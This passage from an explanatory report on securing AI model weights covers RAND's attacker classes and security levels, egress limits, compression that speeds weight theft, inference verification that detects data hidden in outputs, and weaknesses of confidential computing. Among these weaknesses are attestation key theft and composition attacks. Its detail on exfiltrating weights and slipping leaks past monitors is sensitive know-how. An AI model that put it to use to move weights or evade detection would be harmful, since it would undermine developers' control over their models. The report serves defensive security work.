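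(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 0.26

If nine in ten thefts became public, the same lack of public reports would lower the estimate to about 4%. Thieves who post a model online or try to sell it are likely to be noticed, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that such thefts have been rare. It is much weaker evidence that states have rarely stolen models to run or study in secret.

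### How AI strengthens the attacker

RAND marked seven of its 38 routes as ones that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific routes. This was justified for social engineering, because language models were already writing convincing fraudulent messages in 2024.

RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for finding zero-days, with no asterisk. That score would be out of date if an amateur could use a model like Mythos Preview without safeguards. Even with a zero-day, the amateur would still have to get from the first machine to the weights.

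Models used to be bad at long, multi-step attacks. The UK AI Security Institute tests them on a simulated network attack with 32 steps and counts how many runs each model completes. Because errors compound over that many steps, a modest gain in reliability per step can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each step right and could not retry, it would finish all 32 about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish 19% of the time, and at 99% about 72%.

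The same calculation shows why long attacks can be easier to detect. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each step, only 19% of attacks would get through all 32 steps unseen. A model's success in a simulation is therefore good evidence that it can plan and carry out a long attack, but much weaker evidence that it could succeed against an alert team that could cut off its access partway through. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is more worrying in this respect because the target was a real company.

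AI also makes attempts cheaper. At the price RAND cited in 2024, an amateur's $1,000 would buy about 200 million tokens of model output, or roughly 150 million words. Much of it might be useless, but a person who can afford thousands of attempts doesn't need each one to be good. AI also helps defenders find flaws to repair and investigate attacks. OpenAI says its models helped it understand the hidden recorder and trace it to an employee.

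Attackers' use of AI makes RAND's classes harder to apply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them to describe cybercriminals, from an amateur with $1,000 who attempts email fraud to a syndicate of about ten people with $1 million. Each description gives staff, time and budget, but RAND classifies an operation by whether its capability is comparable to that of people with those resources. If one amateur with a good model can do the work of ten experienced professionals, he has the staff and budget of OC1 and the abilities of OC3.

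Which label he gets makes little practical difference. If he counts as OC3, there are many more OC3 attackers than in 2024. If he stays in OC1, defences that RAND's experts thought good enough against amateurs no longer are. Either way, a developer that could stop a certain class in 2024 can't assume that it still can, even if its defences haven't changed. The top class was always going to change, because RAND defines OC5 partly by expertise years ahead of public knowledge. AI now changes the lower classes too, so a promise to withstand "OC3 attackers" means little unless the developer also says which AI tools it assumes they have and when it last tested its defences against them.

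## Security levels and what they measure

RAND matched its five classes of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to give developers and governments a common way to describe how well a system protects its weights. A system at a given level can probably stop the matching class of attacker. RAND also published a benchmark for each level, a list of the minimum measures it thought a developer would need to get there.

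A security level describes which attackers a developer can stop, and its benchmark lists measures for stopping them. A developer reaches SL3 by being able to stop crime syndicates and insiders, whether or not it has implemented every item on the SL3 benchmark. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

| Level | What the system can do, following RAND's definition | Main measures added |
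|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely to stop amateurs (OC1) | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, basic access rules and logs |
| SL2 | Likely to stop most opportunistic professional attacks (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely to stop crime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Dedicated machines for weights, interfaces that resist copying, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
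| SL4 | Likely to stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing (processing data inside protected hardware) |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5) | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |

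The claim for SL5 is weaker than those for the other levels, and RAND's definitions don't specify a probability for "likely". The definitions also describe the kind of operation a system can stop, not how many it will face, so repeated attempts may still succeed.

RAND used its scores for each attack route to assign defences to security levels. A defence against a route first appears in the benchmark at the level matching the weakest class of attacker that scores above 1 on that route, so defences against armed break-ins start at SL4.

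### How the demands grow

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for both levels. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

At SL3, the developer has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access or ability. It responds mainly by shrinking the attack surface, meaning all the places an intruder could attack. Fewer people are allowed to access the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. Staff also sweep the premises for unauthorised devices, such as the recorder found at OpenAI.

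SL4 requires the developer to build its most important safeguards into hardware instead of relying on software. The developer must also vet its investors and give the security team enough authority to resist pressure from other departments. At SL5, security comes before keeping the service running, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to investigate a serious fault. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for that level.

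The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 20% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through 4% of attacks, four would let through 0.16%, and eight about one in 390,000. But these figures hold only if the layers are independent. If a single administrator's password could switch them all off, and an attacker had a 1% chance of stealing it, the attacker's chance of getting through would be at least 1% however many layers there were.

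The experts disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some insisted on the low tens. The SL4 and SL5 benchmarks therefore deserve less confidence than the others, although they matter most for a model that states want to steal.

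### Security levels and AI Safety Levels

Readers often confuse RAND's levels with Anthropic's former AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which also had a level 3. Anthropic introduced ASLs in 2023 in its responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly capable models. The company assessed what a model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. The result determined which precautions the company had to take, including security for the weights and safeguards against misuse by ordinary users.

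An ASL depended on how dangerous the model was. An SL depends on how well a system protects the weights, so a harmless model can be stored at SL4 and a dangerous one at SL1. RAND's levels also don't cover whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers. SL3 includes insiders, but after a revision in May 2025, ASL-3 did not require protection against sophisticated ones. The two scales can still be used together. RAND observed in 2024 that company policies often named the attackers a model needed protection from without specifying concrete security measures, and it offered its benchmarks as a starting point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since proposed a third scale, for algorithmic insights.

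### SL3 as a list of controls

The 2024 benchmark for SL3 added about 40 short entries to those for SL1 and SL2. Entries such as "Insider threat program" gave engineers little to build from. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) replaces that outline with 262 controls that address 31 high-feasibility attack vectors. One control can help against several vectors.

RAND estimates that a developer could put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months. This estimate concerns feasibility and is not evidence that a developer has done it. When it introduced the levels, RAND (2024) also thought developers could adopt its most urgent measures within a year, and noted that none was yet in wide use.

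Six to 12 months is also long compared with the head start that a restricted model provides, which may be only four to seven months for cyber skills. A developer that began working towards SL3 only after finishing a dangerous model could use up the whole head start while the weights remained poorly protected, so the work has to begin before the model exists.

RAND adapted its controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. The catalogue contains more than 1,000 entries, counting optional enhancements, in 20 families such as access control and incident response. Each control states something an organisation or its computers must do, often with a blank for the organisation to fill in. Many security teams and auditors already know the catalogue, which makes RAND's list easier to adopt.

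In another guide, RAND pairs each control for protecting model weights with the threats it reduces. For example, it lists role-based access as a defence against model theft and supply-chain attacks. A developer can use the same reasoning to choose a control for a given attack route, and then identify evidence that the control works.

A crime syndicate might bribe an engineer to copy a checkpoint. RAND gave attackers in this category (OC3) a score of 4 out of 5 for bribery. Its 2024 benchmark for SL3 calls for approval by more than one person, as does the dual authorisation control, AC-3(2), in the NIST catalogue. The organisation specifies which actions need two people, and here it might list copying, exporting or decrypting any file of weights.

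Writing the rule down won't stop the engineer, so the developer must also set up its storage system to refuse the copy until a second authorised person approves it. The engineer must not be able to approve the request from another account, and no single administrator should be able to switch off this requirement.

NIST's companion guide for assessors describes three ways to gather evidence: examine, interview and test. An assessor might examine the settings and the record of past approvals, then ask the approvers what they check. If the approvers accept every request within seconds, the control is a formality. A tester would then try to copy a dummy file using only one approval, using two accounts that belong to the same person, through the administrators' tools, and from a backup.

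If all four attempts fail, the assessor has good evidence that the control worked on those paths that day. Dual authorisation makes bribery harder, but the syndicate could still bribe two people, or the engineer could trick a colleague into approving the copy. This is one reason a single route needs several controls.

### Hard cases

RAND defines the levels for systems, and one model may run on several systems, including some that belong to other companies. News reports often apply a level to a whole company instead. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, for instance, relayed a Financial Times report that placed both developers at or just below SL3.

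If a developer has reached SL3 in its own data centre but also runs the model at a cloud partner that has reached only SL2, the model as a whole is only at SL2. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so one bribed technician at the partner may be able to steal the weights, however good the developer's own defences are. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is meant to prevent this by requiring supply-chain security consistent with the developer's own. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through its own service and three cloud platforms, so a claim of SL3 for that model would have to hold in all four places.

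A developer can also implement all 262 controls and still fall short of SL3. Suppose one control is an alarm for suspicious transfers, but nobody has ever tried to set it off. An auditor who checks only that the alarm exists and that someone is responsible for it will find nothing wrong. But SL3 requires the system to stop an attack, and without testing the alarm, nobody knows whether it would.

Some simple statistics show how much testing it takes to find out. If a test team stages *n* secret transfers and the alarm catches them all, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, is:

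highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten successful tests, the alarm could still be missing 26% of such transfers. The figure falls to about 10% after 30 successful tests and to 1% after about 300. These results apply only to transfers like those the team tried. A thief who sends the file very slowly, or hides it among routine backups, might still get past the alarm. RAND calls for continual testing by skilled attackers at SL3, and at SL4 it adds automated and manual attempts to steal the weights.

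Good encryption makes a stolen disk useless, but weights can also be exposed in use, because chips need them in readable form to answer requests. RAND adds confidential computing at SL4 to protect weights in use, but only "when available". Even its SL5 benchmark exempts weights in production use from complete isolation, and RAND said developers would need more research to serve users at that level.

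A developer might truthfully say that it has SL4 for stored weights and SL2 for weights in use, but a thief will go for the weights in use. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's own use, public service and installation at another organisation. Customers and governments would learn much more from a level for each setting than from a single number.

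A developer can drop a security level without changing anything, because attackers improve. RAND gave crime syndicates a score of 1 for planting a job candidate, so the benchmark includes defences against this attack only from SL4. If AI-generated identities and coached interviews raised that score to 2, the defences would move to SL3, and a developer without them would no longer meet that level. Developers who claim to have reached SL3 should therefore state which version of the benchmark they used.

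### What existing certificates miss

Technology companies often hold security certificates. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means an auditor has confirmed that the organisation has a working system for managing information security. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against set criteria, and the stricter "type 2" version covers how well those controls worked over a period of months. Both are useful evidence of careful management, but neither specifies a class of attacker that the company can stop, so a customer can't infer a security level from them.

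The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines both, along with SP 800-53 and other widely used frameworks. The think tank considered one case, a data centre that trains frontier models and has a single owner and user. It concluded that the frameworks work well in the settings they were written for and that many of their controls remain essential, but that the frameworks were not written with AI training in mind.

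In ordinary computing, having more backups is usually safer, but every extra checkpoint of an AI model gives attackers another model to steal. The foundation found that existing standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints or their integrity. It recommends giving checkpoint storage the same protection as a company's most sensitive systems.

The foundation also found weaknesses in the management tools that can let one break-in spread across a whole cluster. Few companies make specialised AI hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security. Outside classified sites, data-centre standards seldom cover emanations, the electromagnetic and other signals that leak from equipment and can reveal what it is processing.

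NIST has started work on guidance specifically for AI data centres. In the draft of SP 800-239, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026, Guo and Tomlinson identify threats, make basic recommendations and compare these centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST has already adapted its controls. NIST intends the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, so an operator can't yet use it as a checklist.

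The draft also covers only the computing environment, leaving the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related project. RAND's categories for physical access, supply chains and human intelligence contain 15 of its 38 routes, and most of these fall largely in the areas left out. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft does discuss insiders and compromised suppliers as threats. Even so, a data centre could follow the draft completely and still be vulnerable to an attacker who bribes a guard.

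According to the firm, the draft treats the operator of a shared data centre, its customers and the models' owners as jointly responsible for security, with most of the emphasis on the operator. It also recommends human approval for critical steps, such as putting a model into production. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but the firm notes that federal contractors now have to implement SP 800-53, and expects that the new guidance could also appear in contracts.

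The foundation recommends using an overlay until a dedicated standard exists. An overlay is a version of an existing catalogue of security controls, tailored to a particular kind of system. RAND took a similar approach with its 262 controls. NIST is also writing overlays that cover model weights, in a project it has renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

An overlay depends on the controls underneath it. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), which covers simpler, predictive systems, assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls. The foundation advises frontier data centres to start from the stricter "high" set. A developer that added an overlay for weights to the moderate set could therefore have good rules for the weights but weaker protection around them.

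Some gaps need new technology as well as better lists. Conventional security tools inspect data as it enters or leaves a network, but the chips inside a training cluster exchange an enormous amount of traffic with each other. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the networks linking these chips have no points where that traffic can be inspected, and monitoring methods that work in an office may not keep up with it.

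Responding to an alarm is also expensive. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million. An operator with poor monitoring may have to choose between risking that cost on a false alarm and letting a suspicious transfer continue.

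## Limiting how much data can leave the servers

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Model weights are so large that a limit can stretch their transfer over days or weeks, which gives the operator more time to work out whether an alarm is real. The limit can keep working even after an intruder has taken over the server that holds the weights. No practical limit would much delay the theft of a password or a customer list, which involve very little data.

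### How long a transfer takes

The shortest time in which anyone can copy a model over a network is:

time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

Network speeds are given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a trillion-parameter model of 2 terabytes is 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s).

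The delay is useful only if somebody notices the intruder and acts. If the security team has a fixed chance of noticing each day, then:

chance of noticing in time = 1 − (1 − daily chance)^days

If the team had a 5% chance each day of detecting an ongoing theft, it would catch about 61% of thefts that took 18.5 days, but only 1% of those that took 4.4 hours. If the daily chance were 0.1%, it would catch fewer than 2% of even the slower thefts. A developer therefore needs both a low limit on outgoing data and good monitoring.

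An intruder who controls a server can switch off a limit set in that server's own software, so separate equipment has to enforce the limit on the outgoing cable. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research suggests using a cable that physically can't carry data faster than the limit. He also suggests splitting the cable's signal between several independent monitors, some built from unusual hardware, so that one hidden flaw couldn't disable them all.

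The limit must apply to all the servers combined. If 100 servers hold the weights and each may send 10 Mbit/s, together they can send 1 Gbit/s, and the theft again takes 4.4 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

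An egress limit doesn't stop a technician from carrying the weights out on a drive. It also doesn't stop an intruder from running the model on the developer's own machines. Greenblatt considers such misuse less serious than theft, and the developer can at least end it by removing the intruder.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) described the company's first egress limits. It called them preliminary and more experimental than the other new controls, many of which followed established practice. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be low enough that even after a serious break-in, attackers would find it very difficult to steal the model weights before being detected. Setting the limits had already improved the company's ability to detect intruders, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems.

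### What compression does to the estimate

A thief may not need to send the whole model file, because he can compress it first. Developers can use only compression methods that still let the model answer requests quickly, but a thief has to restore the model only once, so he can use methods far too slow for normal service. He can then retrain the model to repair some of the damage caused by compression.

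*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, published in January 2026, measured how much difference this makes. The researchers started from 16-bit weights, so compressing a model by a factor of 16 leaves one bit per parameter. Their best evidence comes from Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, decompressed it, and then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original.

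The restored model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model compressed to the same size with a leading method designed for everyday use scored 23.5%, no better than guessing. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same retraining, so the restored model's ability must have come from the compressed weights and not from the retraining.

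The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The larger Qwen2-7B's score fell much more, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. At 3 bits, it fell to 65.5%. The researchers retrained the model on only 50 million tokens, which may explain part of the loss.

The researchers also suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, might be compressed 160-fold. That figure depends on how closely the restored weights match the originals, and the researchers didn't fully test what the restored model could do. A developer can reasonably plan for 16-fold compression, but the higher figures are conjecture. Even the 16-fold figure comes from a model hundreds of times smaller than the ones that most need protecting.

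For a model with one trillion parameters, the transfer times are:

| Bits per parameter | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (uncompressed) | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |
| 3 | 375 gigabytes | 50 minutes | 8.3 hours | 3.5 days |
| 1 | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

At 10 Mbit/s, compressing a model's weights 16-fold cuts the time needed to steal them from 18.5 days to about 28 hours. A security team with a 5% daily chance of noticing would then catch about 6% of such thefts, down from 61%. The true detection rate could be higher, because compressing the weights on the developer's machines takes computing work that might reveal the intruder, and the study's estimates leave this out.

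The researchers also tested three defences that alter the weights. One was to retrain a model so its weights had fewer of the patterns that compression exploits. This made the weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress, which would add at most three hours to the 28 hours.

Another defense was to keep rewriting the weights in different but equivalent forms, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer with little computation, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

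The researchers preferred forensic watermarking, which hides a code in the weights to record where and when the developer made that copy. Adding the code takes a tenth of a second on one chip, and the code survived retraining on 1.2 million tokens. But the researchers had used about 800 times as many tokens to restore their compressed model, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the code. A watermark is worth adding because it takes so little computing time, but it can only help to trace a model that somebody has already stolen.

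### Why developers can't simply lower the limit

A server that answers users has to send data out. Suppose a popular model produces a trillion tokens a day and each token takes four bytes, roughly the length of the text it stands for. Its legitimate output is then 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the 2-terabyte model. Sending that much takes an average of 370 Mbit/s. A limit of 10 Mbit/s would allow only 27 billion tokens a day, which might be enough for a few approved users but not for the general public.

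An intruder who took over the entire 370 Mbit/s could copy the uncompressed weights in 12 hours. But every customer would lose service, so the theft would be hard to miss. A more realistic danger is that an intruder would use the spare capacity a developer allows for busy periods. If the limit is 20% above average traffic, an intruder could use the difference to send 0.8 terabytes a day without displacing any customers. Copying the uncompressed weights would then take two and a half days, and copying a 125-gigabyte version would take less than four hours.

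Rinberg (2026) makes a similar estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. He guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, at two bytes per token, and that a leading model is also about 1 terabyte. On those figures, an egress limit alone would protect the weights for about a day. A reader suggested that both figures were probably between 1 and 10 terabytes for each data centre, and Rinberg largely agreed.

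Greenblatt had hoped for much more in 2024. He thought a developer might be able to keep a model's total lifetime output below the size of its weights, because a company that expected to generate far more text than it used in training would do better to spend more on training a better model. He still gave only a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful extra defence. A trillion-parameter model that produces a trillion tokens a day generates one token per parameter daily, so keeping lifetime output below the size of the weights looks unrealistic for a popular service.

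Developers can also compress the legitimate output. In Greenblatt's design, the valuable model runs in an inner zone. A weaker model, whose theft the developer could accept, runs in both the inner zone and an outer zone, and predicts what the stronger model will write. Only the information needed to correct these predictions crosses the boundary, and the outer zone uses it to reconstruct the exact answer.

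Rinberg and his co-authors tested this kind of compression in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). Text from real chatbot conversations shrank to 18% of its original size with a general-purpose model, and to 9% with versions adapted to particular subjects. At 9%, the 4 terabytes of daily output in the earlier example would become 360 gigabytes. An intruder using all the permitted traffic would then need five and a half days to take the full weights, instead of 12 hours. But weights compressed to 125 gigabytes would take only about eight hours, so a thief who compresses them can cancel out most of the developer's gain.

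Compressing a model's responses further means giving up their exact wording. In one experiment, Haiku, a small model in Anthropic's Claude family, attempted a problem and then asked the larger Opus ten yes-or-no questions before revising its answer. Only Opus's ten replies, one bit each, had to leave the protected zone. This closed 23 to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, but only 7 to 38% on harder ones. Rinberg calculates that such compression could extend his one day of protection to 250 days if it always worked, but says it isn't ready for real services, where customers who pay for the stronger model would often get a worse answer.

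### Checking that the answers are genuine

Inference verification checks that the answers are what the stated model would have produced, instead of limiting the amount of output. An intruder who hides stolen data in those answers has to change some of them, and the check is designed to find the changes.

A language model writes one token at a time. It scores the possible next tokens and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. The computer generates this randomness from a starting number, called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed can therefore reproduce almost the same answer.

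Repeating the calculation doesn't always give exactly the same output, because computers round numbers and small differences in the order of calculation can change the result. That order may depend on how many other requests a chip is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model outputs. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested four models and found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed even though nobody had tampered with the server.

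Rinberg and colleagues propose a system in which the gateway logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then reruns a secret random sample of the prompts and compares the resulting tokens with the logged ones. If *k* different tokens would pass the check at some point in an answer, an intruder can hide at most log₂ *k* bits there, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two.

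The researchers used this rule to calculate the most data any intruder could send without failing the check. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, this limit was less than 0.5% of normal capacity, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The 200-day figure applies only if the thief sends the weights uncompressed. If the terabyte holds 16-bit weights and the thief compresses them by a factor of 16, the theft takes about 12 days. That is still much longer than the hour and a half the compressed weights would take without verification.

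Verification takes fairly little computation because the trusted server already has the finished answer and can check all its tokens at once, which is several times faster than generating them one by one. If checking an answer takes a third as much computation as producing it, checking one in twenty adds less than 2% to the total. If an intruder altered 1,000 answers, about 50 of them would be in the sample.

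The result holds only if the trusted server and the logs are secure, the intruder doesn't know which answers will be checked, and there is no other way to get data out, such as signals hidden in the timing of messages. The trusted server also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives the developer one more copy to guard. But that server doesn't have to handle customer requests, so the developer can keep it almost entirely disconnected.

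Verification also detects a leak without stopping it. The developer could hold every answer until it passes verification, which would delay answers, or restrict users and chips that produce too many suspicious tokens.

In an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October 2026, Anthropic said it had built a prototype of this idea that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began attaching cryptographic signatures to all its internal token traffic, and has already used them to find one rare, harmless fault.

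The update gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and Anthropic says the aim is to assure the integrity of the output, not to prevent theft. The signatures alone would not expose an intruder who controlled the server that signs the tokens. The prototype is good evidence that verification can run alongside a commercial service, but it is not yet good evidence that verification would detect theft.

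### Raising an alarm without too many false ones

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one token causes frequent false alarms over millions of tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the test designed by Rinberg's team to sound an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in at least 98% of honest runs of 250 responses. Rinberg's team never proposed this rule. They left developers to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens, and the result shows that this decision matters.

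The newer method keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score can rise when a response contains more suspicious mismatches than the honest server normally produces, and can fall otherwise. The alarm sounds if the score reaches 200. A gambler who starts with $1 and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 200 chance, or 0.5%, of ever reaching $200, and the same mathematics applies to the score when the server is honest. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest server's behaviour, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

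This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to set up the monitor. Customers' requests change and developers often update their software, so the monitor may need frequent recalibration.

In tests, the new method raised no false alarms and caught every simulated leak by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. When the intruder knew the seed, results varied by model, so developers have good reason to keep seeds secret. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method detected none of these leaks within 250 responses, not even the fastest one tested, at 0.03 bits per token.

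A leak that slow is a poor way to steal a model. Even if an intruder altered answers across all of the trillion tokens generated each day without triggering the alarm, only about 3.8 gigabytes a day would get out. Stealing the full 2-terabyte model would take about 17 months, and a 125-gigabyte version would take 33 days. But the 250 responses in the test could have carried a few hundred bytes, enough for a password or an encryption key. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup, might need only the key to decrypt it.

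## Protecting weights while they are in use

Data can be at rest on a drive, in transit over a network, or in use in the memory of a machine processing it. Encryption protects files well at rest and in transit, because nobody needs to read them in those states. ETSI, a European standards body, calls for encryption for both in its requirements for AI data centres, plus a separate protected environment for running models, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

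A model in use is harder to protect because the processor has to work on unencrypted weights. If a model has 70 billion two-byte parameters and uses all of them for every token it writes, the chips must read 140 gigabytes per token, or 2.8 terabytes per second for a single answer at 20 tokens per second. According to *CloakLM*, encrypting the chip's memory would slow every read too much, so NVIDIA's AI chips keep the weights there in readable form. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations directly on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for a large language model.

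Several layers of software can normally read a machine's memory. The newsletter writer elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, lists the operating system, the cloud provider's administrative tools and the hypervisor, which lets several customers share one server. An intruder who takes over any of these can read the weights.

Some attackers don't need to break into the server's software to steal a model. *CloakLM* cites the Hermes attack, in which researchers recorded the traffic between a main processor and a graphics chip and rebuilt the neural network exactly. It also cites TunnelS, in which a separate machine running altered driver software copied the chip's memory whenever the connection was idle, while the model kept answering requests as usual.

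### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing closes off part of a machine, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, so that even the machine's operator can't read what is inside. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways to extend an enclave to an AI chip. The chip can have built-in protection, as NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips do, or engineers can build a bridge to the chip from an enclave on the main processor.

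With built-in protection, the developer encrypts the weights on its own machines before sending them to the data centre, and keeps the key on a separate key server. The data centre's operator can store and copy the encrypted file but can't read it.

When the AI chip starts up, it computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It signs the fingerprint with a private key that the manufacturer embedded in the chip, producing a signed report called an attestation. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches a version the developer has approved. If someone has altered even one line of the firmware, the fingerprint changes and the server withholds the decryption key. Each request also contains a new random number for the chip to sign, so an intruder can't reuse an old report.

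If everything matches, the server sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, and the chip decrypts the weights and starts work. The draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues requires the chip to block the host, the machine it is plugged into, from the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and to encrypt its results before letting the host back in. Large models run on many chips at once, so the links between chips need encryption too.

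Each step requires the developer to trust somebody:

| Step | Whom the developer must trust | What happens if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights arrive | The designers of the encryption, and the staff who hold the key | Anyone with a copy of the file may be able to read it |
| The chip attests its state | The manufacturer, which embeds the private key and signs the firmware | A fake or altered chip can pass as genuine |
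| The key server releases the key | The staff who run the server and approve software | They can send the key to a machine of their choice |
| The chip computes in isolated memory | The chip's designers, the programmers of the approved code, and everyone who can touch the machine | An attacker can read the weights from memory |

Confidential computing therefore moves much of the trust from the data centre's operator to the chip's manufacturer. This is a good exchange for a developer that rents its chips, because a bribed technician with an administrator's password can no longer simply read the weights. It protects much less against the developer's own staff, who decide which software the key server accepts. Attestation proves only which code is running, so an approved version that contains a zero-day will still produce a valid attestation.

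*CloakLM* cites estimates that enclaves add about 10 to 20% to response times, so a ten-second answer would take 11 or 12 seconds. According to the paper, most models in service today run without enclaves. Using enclaves on only some machines doesn't help much, because a large model may run across dozens of machines, and any machine without an enclave exposes the weights it holds.

A 2026 NIST draft on AI in the cloud describes confidential computing as encrypting data in memory, so buyers may expect all confidential computing hardware to do this. Enclaves on main processors generally do, but NVIDIA's AI chips only control who may read the memory. Anyone who gets around that control, for instance by attaching a probe, can read the weights unencrypted.

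### Where the protection fails

Thiergart and colleagues name three gaps between commercial AI chips and the requirements of SL5. One is that the AI chip depends on the main processor. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking rely on an enclave in the main processor, which another company usually makes. A serious flaw in that enclave could also expose the AI chip's memory, so the developer has to trust two manufacturers.

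Another gap is that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. In 2025, academic teams placed small, cheap devices between a server's processor and its memory modules and watched or altered the encrypted traffic. The encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, so an observer could recognise repeated values. Some of the researchers used such patterns to recover the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations.

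Stealing an attestation key is more dangerous than reading one machine's memory. An attacker with the key can forge an attestation report for an unprotected computer, and a key server that accepts the report will send that computer the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker may not have to enter the developer's data centre, because he can extract an attestation key from a genuine server he bought himself. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing decryption keys only to individual machines that it has registered and keeps under guard.

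Intel and AMD replied, fairly, that they had not promised protection against attacks requiring this kind of physical access. But a cloud provider's technicians have that access, and RAND judged that crime syndicates had a good chance of bribing staff. Enclaves on rented machines therefore need guards, cameras and locked racks. Thiergart and colleagues would also require tamper protection for the chip's computing cores and memory. This protection might erase the data when somebody opens the case.

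An intruder could still steal weights using only permitted operations. Suppose he controls the host but can run only approved code on the AI chip. The approved operations might include adding two blocks of numbers and sending a result to the host, both of which an ordinary model needs. If he can choose the order and inputs of these operations, he can have the chip add a block of zeros to a block of weights, which leaves the weights unchanged, and send the result out of the enclave to the host.

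Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and see two promising defences. The firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or programmers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these don't leak weights, separately or together. A developer can do the merging without help from the chip maker, though this makes the developer's software more complicated. New hardware features take years to develop, so a developer that wants them has to persuade manufacturers while a chip is still being planned. The draft lists the availability of suitable chips as an open question.

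### Other ways to hide the weights

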